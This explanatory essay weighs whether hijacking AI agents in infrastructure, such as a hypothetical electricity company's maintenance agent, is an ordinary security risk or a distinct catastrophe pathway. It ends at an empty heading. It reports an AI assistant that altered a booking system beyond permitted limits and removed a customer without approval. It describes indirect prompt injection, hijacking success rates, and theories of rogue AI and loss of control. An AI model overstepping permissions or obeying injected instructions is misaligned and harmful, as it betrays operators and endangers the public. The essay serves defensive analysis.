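# Is the hacking of AI systems built into infrastructure an ordinary security problem or a separate route to catastrophe?

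## The question and four tests for answering it

AI agents are software systems that use an AI model to plan and carry out tasks. Companies and governments are connecting them to email, payment systems, industrial equipment and defence networks. This access makes agents useful, but it also makes them worth attacking, because someone who takes control of an agent can use every system it can reach.

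People who work on security and on AI safety disagree about how to classify attacks on integrated AI, meaning AI with standing access to systems that an organisation or public service depends on. On the ordinary-security view, they are a form of known IT risk that existing practice can manage if suitably adapted. On the distinct-pathway view, they could cause catastrophe in a way that existing security practice does not cover, so that even an AI with entirely good intentions becomes dangerous once enough depends on it. Catastrophe here means harm on the scale of mass death or lasting social breakdown, from which recovery is doubtful. A temporary regional blackout does not count, even if it is very expensive.

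### Agents, access and hijacking

A language model by itself turns text into more text. Developers make it an agent by adding software that feeds it information and lets it use tools, such as an email account or a command line. The model picks an action, the software executes it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model picks the next action. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), defines an agent by the same two parts, a generative model and "scaffolding software" that equips it to act. From here on, "AI agent" refers only to such systems that act without a person approving each step.

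The Australian Signals Directorate wrote the guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It gives "Minimise downtime for this server" as a typical goal for an agent. A chatbot would respond to that request with advice, but an agent may log in and change the settings.

Integrating an agent means giving it accounts or keys that stay valid from one task to the next. For example, a company has integrated an agent if the agent has standing access to the payment system and can pay invoices overnight. A clerk asking a chatbot to explain an invoice doesn't count, because the chatbot gets no such access.

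Every such connection gives outsiders a place to try to influence the system, enter it or take data from it. Security engineers call all of these places together the attack surface. An agent's attack surface includes the usual software and logins, as well as the web pages the agent searches, the documents it retrieves, its stored memory, and any tool that sends text back to it.

An attacker can misuse an agent's access by conventional means, such as stealing the key the agent uses to log in. Another method is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in an AI model's input that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a 2025 technical blog post from CAISI, attributes the problem to the way developers build agents.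 The model receives trusted instructions from the developer and untrusted material from outside as one combined input. An email can therefore look like ordinary business and contain commands that the agent obeys. Some defences exist, but they have not eliminated the problem.

CAISI's staff also measured how often the trick works. They used an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024 that is now several generations old. In a simulated office, they gave the agent a legitimate task that exposed it to data containing an attack. The strongest attack in the existing test suite succeeded 11% of the time, while attacks that CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute designed for that model succeeded 81% of the time. In a separate comparison across five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to running a hostile program, the average success rate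 rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% when the testers could try 25 times. These percentages don't measure how vulnerable today's models are, but the lessons about method are more likely to still apply. A defence that stops known attacks may fail against one designed for the model it protects, and an attacker who can easily retry has a better chance of success than a single trial suggests.

The harm an attack causes depends on what the agent is allowed to do. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners imagine a company that lets an agent approve purchases and write to vendors. For convenience, the company gives it wide access to finance, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the start. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses it to alter contracts and approve payments. This triggers no alarm because the logs show a trusted agent using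 its own permissions. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, a privileged program that acts on an outsider's instructions. Their standard remedy is least privilege, which means giving each program or person only the access its task requires. This reduces the blast radius, which is everything an attacker can damage or reach after compromising one component.

### An electricity company

The running example is an imaginary regional electricity company that uses an AI agent for maintenance. The agent reads emails from suppliers, so text from outside the company reaches it every day. It schedules maintenance and places orders. It also recommends switching operations, which involve opening or closing switches to route power around the network or isolate equipment for repair. Control-room staff decide whether to act on its recommendations.

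The switches and their controllers are part of the company's operational technology, which consists of physical equipment, such as pumps, turbines and switches, and the computers and controllers that run it. The agent cannot command this equipment directly and can affect the switches only through the advice it gives.

### Alignment and security engineering

Two fields bear on whether such an agent is safe to use, and they developed in response to different concerns. One is research on alignment, the property that an AI system tries to do what its developers and legitimate users intend. The other is security engineering, the design and running of systems so that they keep working as intended when someone attacks them.

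Alignment can fail without an attacker. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted a news report about an AI assistant asked to book gym classes for a user. The assistant modified the booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted timeframe. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not put them back. The user had not explicitly approved either step.

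Hijacking can cause harm even when the AI system is aligned. An agent that is trying to serve its employer may mistake a forged email for its employer's instructions and act on it. In its request for information, CAISI lists adversarial attacks and deliberately planted backdoors separately from uncompromised models that pursue misaligned objectives. But hijacking and misalignment may look identical to an engineer who finds a strange order in the purchasing log.

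### Critical tries

Engineers usually learn from failure, but a critical try is a deployment whose failure could not be corrected afterwards, so the lesson would come too late to use. The idea comes from the debate about AI alignment, where people have long worried that developers will have to get alignment right on the "first critical try".

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this worry in a series of essays, *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He begins with AIs "going rogue", which means seeking power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended, for example by resisting shutdown, escaping from their operating environment or acquiring resources without permission. He calls it a "loss of control" if enough of this happens, uncorrected, that such AIs come to hold most of the power in the world and people are pushed aside or killed.

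Carlsmith says humanity is in a "global vulnerability condition" when some AI, or some set of AIs, would have a real chance of permanently disempowering humanity if people made no active effort to stop it. Humanity's safety then depends on some mixture of restricting what AIs are able to do (option control) and shaping their goals (motivation control). On his reading, anyone who talks of a "first critical try" is predicting that the world will enter this condition at some point.

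In the classic version of the story, a single superintelligent AI has a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that it could take over the world by itself. Carlsmith finds this disturbingly plausible if capabilities jump very fast, but he thinks people may well be able to avoid it. He is less hopeful about the weaker versions. The natural check on one very powerful AI is other powerful AIs, but those might join it or go rogue separately at around the same time.

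Testing does not solve this problem. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith describes the core difficulty as "generalization without room for mistakes". The only direct way to find out whether an AI would turn down a real chance to take over is to give it one, so developers have to infer the answer from its behaviour in situations where a bad choice does no lasting damage. Carlsmith does not think this is hopeless. He is confident that his best friend Bob would not kill him given the chance, though Bob has never had the chance, and the moon landing succeeded on the first attempt that mattered. How frightening a critical try is should therefore depend on how likely it is to fail. One success is not enough, however, because each move into a new class of dangerous situations is another try.

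### The argument applied to an aligned AI

All of this concerns what AIs might choose to do. Carlsmith sets misuse aside, and he does not count an AI as rogue when the person who deployed it wanted the harm, as when a doomsday cult deploys a chatbot to destroy the world. Hijacking is hard to classify under this scheme. The hijacker is neither the user nor the designer, so a hijacked agent does something that neither of them intended. But the agent's motives may be good, and the rest of his analysis is about motives.

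One of his observations still applies to hacking. When people voluntarily give AIs power, they make later rogue behaviour more effective. For example, an AI can sabotage a laboratory's cybersecurity more easily if it already does most of the security work. An intruder who took over that AI would have the same advantage.

The distinct-pathway view builds on this. Its argument about aligned systems has three steps:

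1. The AI holds authority whose abuse would be irrecoverable.
2. An attacker can direct that authority.
3. So the AI's own good motives do not make the deployment safe.

The danger here comes from what an operator has delegated to an AI, whereas in Carlsmith's scenarios it comes mostly from how capable the AIs are. Even a fairly simple program could have enough authority to cause a catastrophe if someone connected it to the wrong system. In principle, this kind of critical try could arrive well before any AI is able to overpower humanity.

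The argument alone cannot settle the factual question of whether operators have delegated that kind of authority or are likely to. The electricity company's agent does not obviously have any. It can order the wrong transformer or give bad advice about a switch, but neither error is close to lasting social breakdown. Anyone who defends the opening premise has to show how failures like these could lead to harm from which a society could not recover.

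The claim that an attacker can direct the authority also needs evidence, and CAISI's experiments supply only some of it. In those experiments, testers got an office agent to give away files and run programs. The argument requires that an attacker be able to direct the same authority that could cause ruin. Operators may guard such an important control better than a shared calendar, but that can't be assumed, because permissions can loosen for convenience, as in the example of the imaginary purchasing agent above.

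Alignment might even make AI systems easier for an attacker to steer. *The AI Alignment Paradox*, an opinion article in *Communications of the ACM*, argues that "more virtuous AI is more easily made vicious". The methods it lists include manipulating a model's internal state and editing its input. Someone who can only send emails to an electricity company has no access to the internal state, so input editing is the relevant method here. If the paradox is real, it strengthens the second premise specifically for well-aligned systems, but the effect still needs to be measured.

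An attacker can get past an agent's good motives by deceiving it about what its legitimate users want, or can bypass its judgement by stealing its keys. A well-aligned agent that is also hard to fool would resist the deception but could do nothing about the theft, so alignment may help a good deal without being enough. *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones* makes a similar argument, starting from attackers who bring their own unaligned models. Since such models will exist whatever careful developers do, it recommends defending the places those attackers would strike.

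The argument also does not show that any given deployment is unsafe. Tight limits on an agent's options might protect the public whatever the agent's goals and whoever is steering it. This applies Carlsmith's idea of option control to cases where an outsider is steering the agent.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, is more hopeful. It argues that an aligned but exploitable AI "would not necessarily pose a danger", especially if it could improve itself and so repair its own weaknesses. This is more reassuring about a future superintelligence than about a maintenance agent, which cannot rebuild itself between tasks. The essay's subjective guesses, made in March 2023, are less hopeful. They give a 35% chance that AI systems will never become robust enough to prevent catastrophic exploitation and a 45% chance that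 they will do so only after transformative AI arrives, which leaves 20% for a solution in time. In the worst case, where even superintelligent systems stay exploitable, the essay predicts a volatile world that might collapse into chaos as systems keep exploiting one another, or settle into deterrence or an explicit agreement.

### Four tests

Asking whether hijacked AI is a "distinct" risk combines several questions, and people answering different ones can easily believe they disagree. CAISI separated two of them when it asked the public which threats to agents differ from threats to traditional software and where existing best practice might not suit agents. *SoK* (2026), a survey of advanced AI in critical infrastructure, distinguishes the structure of the security risk from its magnitude and concludes that AI changes both. Four tests cover these questions.

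One test is whether the attack exploits a kind of weakness that ordinary software does not have. CAISI lists faulty login mechanisms as a risk that agents share with other programs, and indirect prompt injection as a novel one. Yet CAISI's staff have also described agent hijacking as the latest form of an "age-old" security problem. The test is evidently hard to apply, because the answer depends on how finely one sorts weaknesses into kinds.

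A separate test is whether the scale of harm is new compared with the same attack on the same organisation before it adopted AI. Harm can grow because one agent has broad authority, so compromising it can do widespread damage. It can also grow through common-mode failure, in which many systems fail at once from one shared cause, such as a flaw in a model that many utilities use. A risk can pass this test and still fall far short of catastrophe. An attack that does ten times the usual damage would pass, for example, but society may still recover from it within a month.

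Another test is whether defenders need new countermeasures. Organisations already protect agents partly with methods borrowed from conventional security, such as least privilege. They also use methods with no close precedent, such as the instruction hierarchy, which sets whose instructions a model should follow first when two sets conflict. A new kind of weakness does not always require a new countermeasure, because a company can deal with even a very strange flaw in an agent by removing the agent's access to anything valuable.

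The last test is whether different people must act. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give separate advice to the developers, sellers and operators of agents, which reflects the limits on what each group can do. The electricity company can withdraw its agent's permission to place orders, but it cannot retrain the model inside. There may also be problems that none of the three groups can solve. *SoK* treats common-model exposure, shared cloud services and cross-border AI supply chains as challenges for the international community.

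The same risk can pass one test and fail the others. Suppose that thirty electricity companies, each of which used to run its own scheduling software, all move to agents from a single vendor. A thief then tricks one of the vendor's administrators into giving up a password. This risk passes the test of scale, because the thief can now interfere with thirty companies in an afternoon, where one stolen password used to give access to only one. It fails the other three tests because password theft is an old method, the remedies (a physical security key for the administrator, tighter limits on the account) are also old, and the vendor's security team was always responsible for them.

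An attack can also exploit what may well be a new kind of weakness and do no harm, as when a sentence hidden in a web page makes an office AI agent forward the lunch menu to a stranger.

So the ordinary-security view can be right about the password and its remedies while the distinct-pathway view is right about the thirty companies. The six agencies behind the Australian guidance hold something like this mixed position. They want organisations to manage agents within established security frameworks, and they warn that autonomy can amplify conventional risks. But the two views conflict over whether existing practice, once adapted, covers the attacks that could end in catastrophe. The distinct-pathway view is right on this point only if some risk passes both the test of countermeasures and a far more demanding version of the test of scale, in which the harm is beyond recovery.

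## The case that this is ordinary cybersecurity

The ordinary-security view can take the form of a four-step argument:

1. AI systems are IT systems.
2. A hijacked agent can do only what its access allows.
3. Known controls can limit that access, detect abuse of it and restore service afterwards.
4. The organisations that run agents have good reason to apply those controls.

If all of this is true, a hijacked agent is a job for the people who already deal with stolen passwords and ransomware. The technical claims hold up fairly well for an organisation that follows current official advice. The claim about motives is harder to defend because it depends on what operators do, and there is little evidence about that.

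### AI systems as IT systems

In guidance published in May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners place AI security inside established cybersecurity frameworks because "AI systems are fundamentally IT systems". An agent runs on ordinary hardware, communicates over ordinary networks and logs in to ordinary services, so it faces the usual threats to all of these. The agencies add that AI risks become harder to distinguish from other security risks as a business uses AI in more of its operations.

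It is hard to dispute that AI systems are IT systems, but it doesn't follow that ordinary IT security is enough for them. An aircraft's autopilot is also an IT system, but that doesn't mean the airline's IT department should certify it. In the same document, the agencies say that agents are harder to secure than traditional digital systems, that rules made for human staff do not always work for agents, and that the relevant standards are immature. Their recommendation makes most sense as advice about who should do the work. A company that already has people managing accounts, watching logs and responding to intrusions should put them in charge of its agents too.

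The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, has collected a much wider range of opinion. In its January 2026 request for information, CAISI asked which security practices work, how widely people have adopted them, and which threats are new. It also mentioned possible future risks to critical infrastructure and "catastrophic harms to public safety", but its example of catastrophe was the development and use of weapons such as chemical and biological ones, not the failure of a power grid.

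More than 930 organisations and individuals had replied by the March deadline, according to the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a roundup for the Technology Policy Institute, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) put the number of substantive replies at just over 80. These came from AI developers (including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic), cloud and security companies, banks, consultancies, trade associations and university researchers. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns about extreme risks from AI, also replied. Wallsten and Oh Lam list no electricity or water companies, though they do list Hitachi, which makes equipment for power grids.

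NIST also published its own account of the replies, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (NIST AI 800-5; Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). It found wide agreement both that agents bring novel threats and that the fundamental principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting.

BSA, a trade group for software companies, gave a fairly typical list of threats, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Agents act on the real world without waiting for a person. They switch between tools, so a fixed policy written for one tool may not suit the next. They retain information, so an attacker can plant something that takes effect later. And they can respond differently to the same input, which makes them hard to control with simple rules. Respondents worried most about indirect prompt injection. Britain's cybersecurity agency has warned that developers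 may never fully eliminate it. Some filers cited research in which attackers who adapted to a model's defences got past them more than 90% of the time. For that reason, Wallsten and Oh Lam report, respondents explicitly rejected "the model will refuse" as a security control.

Instead, they recommended mostly familiar measures: least privilege, isolating the agent from other systems, and monitoring it while it runs. Several companies also wanted at least one "deterministic" layer of enforcement outside the model, meaning ordinary code that checks each action against fixed rules. For example, it might block any payment to a bank account that is not on file, whatever justification the model gives. The most common position in the docket was that NIST should add material on agents to its existing frameworks rather than build a new regime.

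One existing practice that fits badly is how security incidents are defined. Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that the federal definitions do not suit cases where an authorised agent causes the harm. Incident rules generally cover unauthorised actions, but a hijacked agent may have valid permission for every step it takes.

This consensus deserves somewhat less weight because both halves of it suit the people who expressed it. Security vendors benefit if customers believe the threats are new, and companies that want to avoid new regulation benefit if everyone agrees that existing frameworks are adequate. The trade associations did ask for voluntary guidance. But the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a university research group with no agent to sell, also wanted to extend the existing frameworks. The replies are decent evidence that agents have a new kind of weakness and that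 many of the remedies are old. They provide little evidence about whether those remedies are strong enough for a power grid, which was outside most respondents' business.

### The procurement agent

The purchasing agent imagined by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is a good test of the claims about access and controls. Besides the compromised tool and the agent's excessive access, the scenario includes other agents at the company that have come to rely on the purchasing agent's output and now act on it without checking.

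Little of this requires a new theory of security. A company that let one clerk choose suppliers, sign contracts and release payments would risk the same fraud, and accountants have long insisted on separating those duties. The agencies recommend much the same for agents. A company can divide the work among agents with fixed roles, so that the agent reading vendors' messages does not also make payments. It can check permissions at every request, rather than only at launch as in the scenario, and issue credentials that expire when the job is done. It can limit the agent to approved tools and recheck those tools regularly. It can also require a person's approval for actions where a mistake would be serious.

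Suppose the company does all this and an attacker still takes over the paying agent. If the agent may pay up to $5,000 at a time, and only to suppliers on file, the attacker cannot send a million dollars to a new account. But he could reach the same total with 200 payments to a supplier he has bribed, so the company needs a daily cap as well. Docusign, which sells software for signing contracts, raised a similar worry in its reply to NIST, that an agent could renew a million-dollar contract with no checkpoint.

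The best feature of the ordinary-security view is that limits like these work whatever trick the attacker uses, even if the model detects nothing. The company can be completely wrong about how well its agent detects forged emails and still know roughly how much money it could lose.

Detection is weaker. The agencies acknowledge that monitoring tools usually learn what normal behaviour looks like, and may miss an impostor using a trusted agent's identity until something plainly abnormal happens. Better authentication between agents would help against impostors, but not against a hijacking that leaves the agent's identity intact. The other agents would receive a message that did come from the purchasing agent, and its valid signature would not show that someone had tricked the sender. The agencies suggest comparing an agent's stated intentions with its actions, and checking its reports against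 system logs. But several respondents to NIST described standards for logging and monitoring agents as underdeveloped.

The scenario also shows that "access" has to mean more than a list of permissions. Consensys' *AI agents are handling real money* (2026), a summary of the blockchain software company's reply to NIST, defines agents as "software with delegated authority" and names abuse of that authority as the key risk. Such authority can be broad. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a company lets an agent install software updates and write to any file. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it, even though the employee could not have deleted the logs directly.

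An agent can also cause things it has no permission to do, by persuading a person or another agent to do them. It may also combine tools in ways nobody foresaw, or find a flaw that lets it widen its own permissions. So the claim that a hijacked agent can do only what its access allows is true if "access" includes everything the agent can bring about, directly or through others. But a security team usually has only a list of permissions, which covers less than that. This difference matters most where people routinely act on an agent's advice, such as in a control room.

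### The electricity company's defences

The imaginary electricity company's agent gives that sort of advice. Guidance for such companies comes from nine agencies in seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is separate from CAISI. Their *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) uses the Purdue Model, a standard way of mapping industrial networks that sorts equipment into levels by how close it is to the physical process.

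| Level | What is there | AI that CISA and its partners describe | At the electricity company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and devices that act on the process | None running here, but the sensors supply data for AI | Temperature sensors, switches |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small predictive models that spot anomalies or balance loads | The controllers that operate the switches |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Models that flag early signs of faults | Displays for a single substation |
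| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Models that predict maintenance needs and advise operators | The control room and its archive of readings |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | AI agents and language models | The maintenance agent |

The maintenance agent reads suppliers' emails and places orders, so it belongs on the business network. It also needs information from the plant, such as which transformers are running hot, and a careless engineer might give it a login to the systems at level 3. The guidance instead recommends that the plant network push selected data outwards, ideally through a one-way link, and that the agent work on the copy. Someone who hijacks the agent then has no standing connection into the plant.

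Under this arrangement, a hijacker with complete control of the agent can place bad orders, read the exported data and write false recommendations, but cannot open a switch. If a recommendation looks odd, control-room staff can ignore it or check it against a source the agent does not touch, such as a voltage reading or the sound of the machine. The agencies want every process that uses AI to have a fallback to conventional automation or manual operation, and they want contracts that let the operator turn off a vendor's AI features. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants.

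For this company, the claims about access and controls look sound. The worst plausible result is probably a switching plan that endangers a repair crew or cuts power to a district until staff restore it by hand. That would be grave for the crew, but far from a catastrophe as defined here.

Two things could weaken these defences. The exported data may itself be worth stealing. The agencies point out that network diagrams and equipment inventories stay valuable for a long time to attackers, who could use them to plan a more conventional attack on the plant. Some industrial equipment also now comes with AI built in, and may need an internet connection to work. A company that keeps its agent on the business network could still end up with a connected model at level 1 when it installs a new controller, which is why the agencies tell operators to demand details from vendors.

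The staff are a bigger worry, because a human override protects the public only if people use it. The guidance warns that operators who rely heavily on AI may pay less attention and lose the skills to run equipment manually, which the fallback depends on. An attacker would probably fail by sending one absurd recommendation, but would have a better chance by letting the agent give excellent advice for eight months and then changing a single line in a switching plan.

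The guidance also covers accidents more thoroughly than attacks. Its worked example is an AI system meant to predict the failure of an industrial generator 30 days in advance, and the only risk listed is that the company might replace equipment too early. An attacker would more likely want the system to report a failing generator as healthy. Other parts of the document do cover attackers, and advise testing AI systems by attacking them and keeping logs for investigators. But an engineer who copied the example would have planned for the system's mistakes and not for someone using it against the company.

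### Earning trust in smaller jobs

Controls help only where operators apply them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give reasons to expect that operators will do so. They argue that AI will spread through society slowly and under human control, much as electricity and the internet did.

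A central part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case is that organisations give an AI system a consequential role only after it has performed reliably in less critical ones. They imagine telling a robot to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. A robot that took this literally might break traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it well before considering it for a more serious job. Narayanan and Kapoor offer this as a reply to fears of misaligned AI, but it also supports the ordinary-security view, because if systems must prove reliable before they get more access, a poorly secured agent should fail while the stakes are low.

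Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is self-driving cars. Waymo, which deployed its cars cautiously, leads the industry. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. They think carelessness helped cause these failures, and that regulators' power to revoke licences played a small but useful part.

Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples supports their argument less well. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It scored well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do because they suspect sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why adoption is slow where safety matters. Yet hospitals were already using the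 tool when these problems came to light, so they had given it a consequential role because of a misleading test.

Incentives also vary by industry. A careless robotaxi company loses customers and its licence, and everyone can see whose car crashed. A blackout costs the public far more than the electricity company loses in sales. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that companies cut corners on safety when others bear the cost, and look to regulation to correct this. Standards may help even without a new law. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect that anything NIST publishes on agents, even if voluntary, will become the benchmark for reasonable care in negligence suits and be included in government contracts and insurance terms. An operator that ignored it would then risk losing money itself.

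### Reliability and attack

Even if organisations give more responsibility only to agents that have been reliable, a record of good work may show very little about how an agent behaves under attack. Ordinary failures happen more or less at random, whereas an attacker looks for an input that causes a failure and then uses it on purpose.

According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Princeton researchers told NIST that critical infrastructure needs reliability of between 99.9% and 99.999%, a standard they contrasted with the performance of today's agents. If the electricity company's agent meets the top of that range, it mishandles one email in 100,000. At 200 emails a day, it will make a mistake by chance once every 500 days on average. An attacker who has found wording that causes a mistake can send it immediately. Even accurate records may give the company no warning, because nobody had sent that email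 before.

Researchers who measure agents treat everyday reliability and resistance to attack as separate properties. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of tests, distinguishes robustness to deliberate attack from robustness to equipment failures, changed surroundings and differently worded instructions. AgentDojo, one of the benchmarks it describes, measures how useful an agent is in normal conditions, how useful it remains under attack, and how often the attacker achieves a chosen goal. Measuring all three would be unnecessary if everyday reliability predicted resistance to attack. CAISI's hijacking experiments also support the distinction, because an agent that resisted most of the existing attacks was hijacked by most of those designed for it.

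Kapoor and Narayanan's later work makes the idea of earned trust more demanding. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), written with Stephan Rabanser and other colleagues, borrows its standards from fields such as nuclear engineering. It covers how consistent and robust an agent is, whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail, and how bad the consequences are when it does. It also warns that a more capable agent is not automatically more reliable. Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) cited this work in their reply to NIST and classed reliability failures as security threats. That seems right, because an agent that deletes records by mistake does the same damage as one that deletes them for an intruder. But an agent that makes few mistakes may still be easy to hijack.

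Promoting agents on their record has a further problem. Attackers target systems they can gain from, and an agent that books meeting rooms offers very little. It could run for two years without facing a skilled attacker, and its clean record would be partly due to having nothing worth taking. The company could then promote it to a job where it faces a skilled attacker in the first week.

An organisation can partly fix this by attacking its own agent before each promotion, using testers who adapt their methods to that agent and try many times. Both sets of government guidance recommend such exercises. Earned trust then becomes a reasonable policy, but organisations no longer follow it just by looking after their own productivity, because someone has to pay for the testers.

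Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse belong "downstream" of the model, in the systems where an attack would do its damage. Their example is an attacker who uses AI to write phishing emails. The model cannot distinguish a persuasive email meant for marketing from one meant for fraud, so training it to refuse will either block honest users or fail to stop criminals. Email filters, browser protections and limits on what a stolen account can do work whether a person or an AI wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor believe these defences would also help against misaligned AI.

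The attacker in that example uses his own model, whereas a hijacker takes over someone else's, but the reasoning carries over quite well. The maintenance agent often cannot tell a real change of delivery address from a forged one, because the evidence is in a phone call or a contract it can't access. The company could give the agent more records to help it judge, but this would violate least privilege and let a hijacker read those records too. It's safer to have the payment system reject the change until someone has called the supplier.

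Narayanan and Kapoor are less optimistic about safeguards like the control room, where a person has to approve every action. They expect that the person will start approving actions without properly checking them, or that a less careful competitor will win. They prefer monitoring that alerts a person when something looks wrong, automatic cut-offs, and actions that people can reverse. The electricity company could follow this advice by having conventional software test every proposed switching plan against the known state of the network, and block any plan that would cut off a hospital or energise a line under repair. Staff would still decide on the plans that passed.

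Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their argument. They also concede that an agent controlling almost every consumer device could cause catastrophically widespread data loss, and they see such concentration of power as the larger problem.

### Low-risk tasks in critical infrastructure

The main difficulty for the ordinary-security view is that the agencies that endorse it recommend limits on AI agents that current use seems to exceed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and should never give them broad or unrestricted access. Yet they also note that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence, where they "support mission-critical capabilities".

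These statements may be compatible, because many of the agents at critical infrastructure companies may do routine work, such as ordering food for a power company's canteen. The term "mission-critical" is harder to reconcile with this explanation, though it could describe an agent that drafts reports for the people who make the real decisions. Alternatively, operators may have already gone further than the agencies think wise. The document does not describe the deployments in enough detail to tell which explanation is right.

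The advice to keep agents out of sensitive roles also suggests that existing practice cannot secure them there. The agencies write that current evaluation methods can leave gaps that make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably, and that organisations should prioritise containment and reversibility over efficiency until practices mature.

A defender of the ordinary-security view can reply that refusing to connect something is itself an established security practice, and one of the most effective. Engineers have kept dangerous equipment off the internet for decades without needing a new discipline. This is a good reply, but it reduces the view to the claim that existing practice can manage hijacked agents provided that operators keep them away from anything vital. Operators would then give up much of what vendors are offering. They would also have to maintain the restriction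 through years of good performance, despite cost pressure and less strict competitors.

The agencies say that organisations often grant permissions too broadly when they design these systems, and give the examples of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. "Often" here is a judgement by people who see many incidents rather than a measurement. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for online identity, said in its reply to NIST that users and agents expect fine-grained control over access, but the infrastructure to provide it is still maturing. Some operators who want to apply least privilege to an agent may therefore lack the tools to do it well.

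Riggs and colleagues found wide agreement among those who replied to NIST that security concerns are holding back the adoption of agents. If they are right, at least some organisations are waiting until they trust the technology, as Narayanan and Kapoor predict. But the organisations that wait are probably the more careful ones, and attackers can target the rest.

Narayanan and Kapoor called the speed of adoption a key thing to watch. In 2025 they had seen no examples of rapid adoption in consequential tasks, even where there was no regulation. About a year later, six security agencies described agents at work in critical infrastructure and defence. The agencies give no figures and the agents may have little authority, so this does not refute the prediction. Testing it would require counting how many utilities have agents that can write to systems at level 3 or below, and how many of those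 agents have access they do not need. CAISI asked respondents how far developers and operators had adopted the relevant security practices, but Wallsten and Oh Lam's roundup of the replies contains recommendations and no adoption rates.

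## Whether attacks in ordinary language are a new kind of weakness

Limits on an agent's access matter so much because developers do not yet know how to make a model reliably ignore an attacker's instructions. Databases once had a very similar flaw, which programmers learned to fix. How new prompt injection is depends partly on whether the same fix can work on a language model.

### The cure for SQL injection

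Programs send commands to most databases in a language called SQL. Suppose the electricity company has a web page where suppliers type their name to see their unpaid invoices. The program behind the page starts with an unfinished command ("find the invoices belonging to..."), adds whatever the supplier typed, and sends the result to the database as one line of text. The database uses punctuation, such as quotation marks, to tell which parts of the line are commands and which are values.

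In SQL injection, an attacker types a name, a quotation mark and a command where a supplier would type only a name to see the invoices. The database treats the quotation mark as the end of the name and runs the command, which might copy every supplier's bank details.

The fix is a parameterised query. The program first sends the database a complete command with a blank in it, and the database interprets that command before it receives any text from the supplier. The program then sends the supplier's text separately, and the database puts it in the blank as a value, without searching it for commands. Whatever an attacker types, the database only looks for a supplier with that name, so the defence works even if nobody recognises the attack.

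Programmers were slow to adopt the fix for SQL injection. The attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after they were first described, and are now rare in websites, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote the article in December 2025 because security professionals kept assuming that prompt injection was the same problem as SQL injection.

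### One sequence of tokens

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The input that CAISI described, which combines the company's instructions with a supplier's email, reaches the model as one sequence of tokens. The model calculates which token is likely to come next, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Every token can affect the result through the same calculation. No earlier step fixes which tokens are instructions, so the software can't put the email in a blank reserved for data.

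Developers can put markers around the email and tell the model not to follow any instructions between them. But the model processes the markers and the warning as tokens, just as it does the email, so they only make it less likely that the model will follow instructions in the email. As David C puts it, inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'", so developers may never remove prompt injection as thoroughly as they removed SQL injection.

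The article compares the model to a confused deputy, a privileged program that acts on an outsider's instructions. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it check whose authority each request has. David C calls language models "inherently confusable". A model would have to make that check by reading the same text that is meant to confuse it.

David C therefore advises designers to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can use. When a model reads text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level, a rule David C takes from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. David C also advises buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection, and says that an organisation that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may have to do the job without a language model.

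This doesn't prove that the problem is permanent, and David C writes only that there is "a good chance" it is. A model with no built-in boundary between commands and information might still learn one that holds in practice. People have no such boundary built in either, yet most clerks don't obey a letter just because it contains a command. Experiments are needed to find out how well models can learn this.

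### Defences against an attacker who adapts

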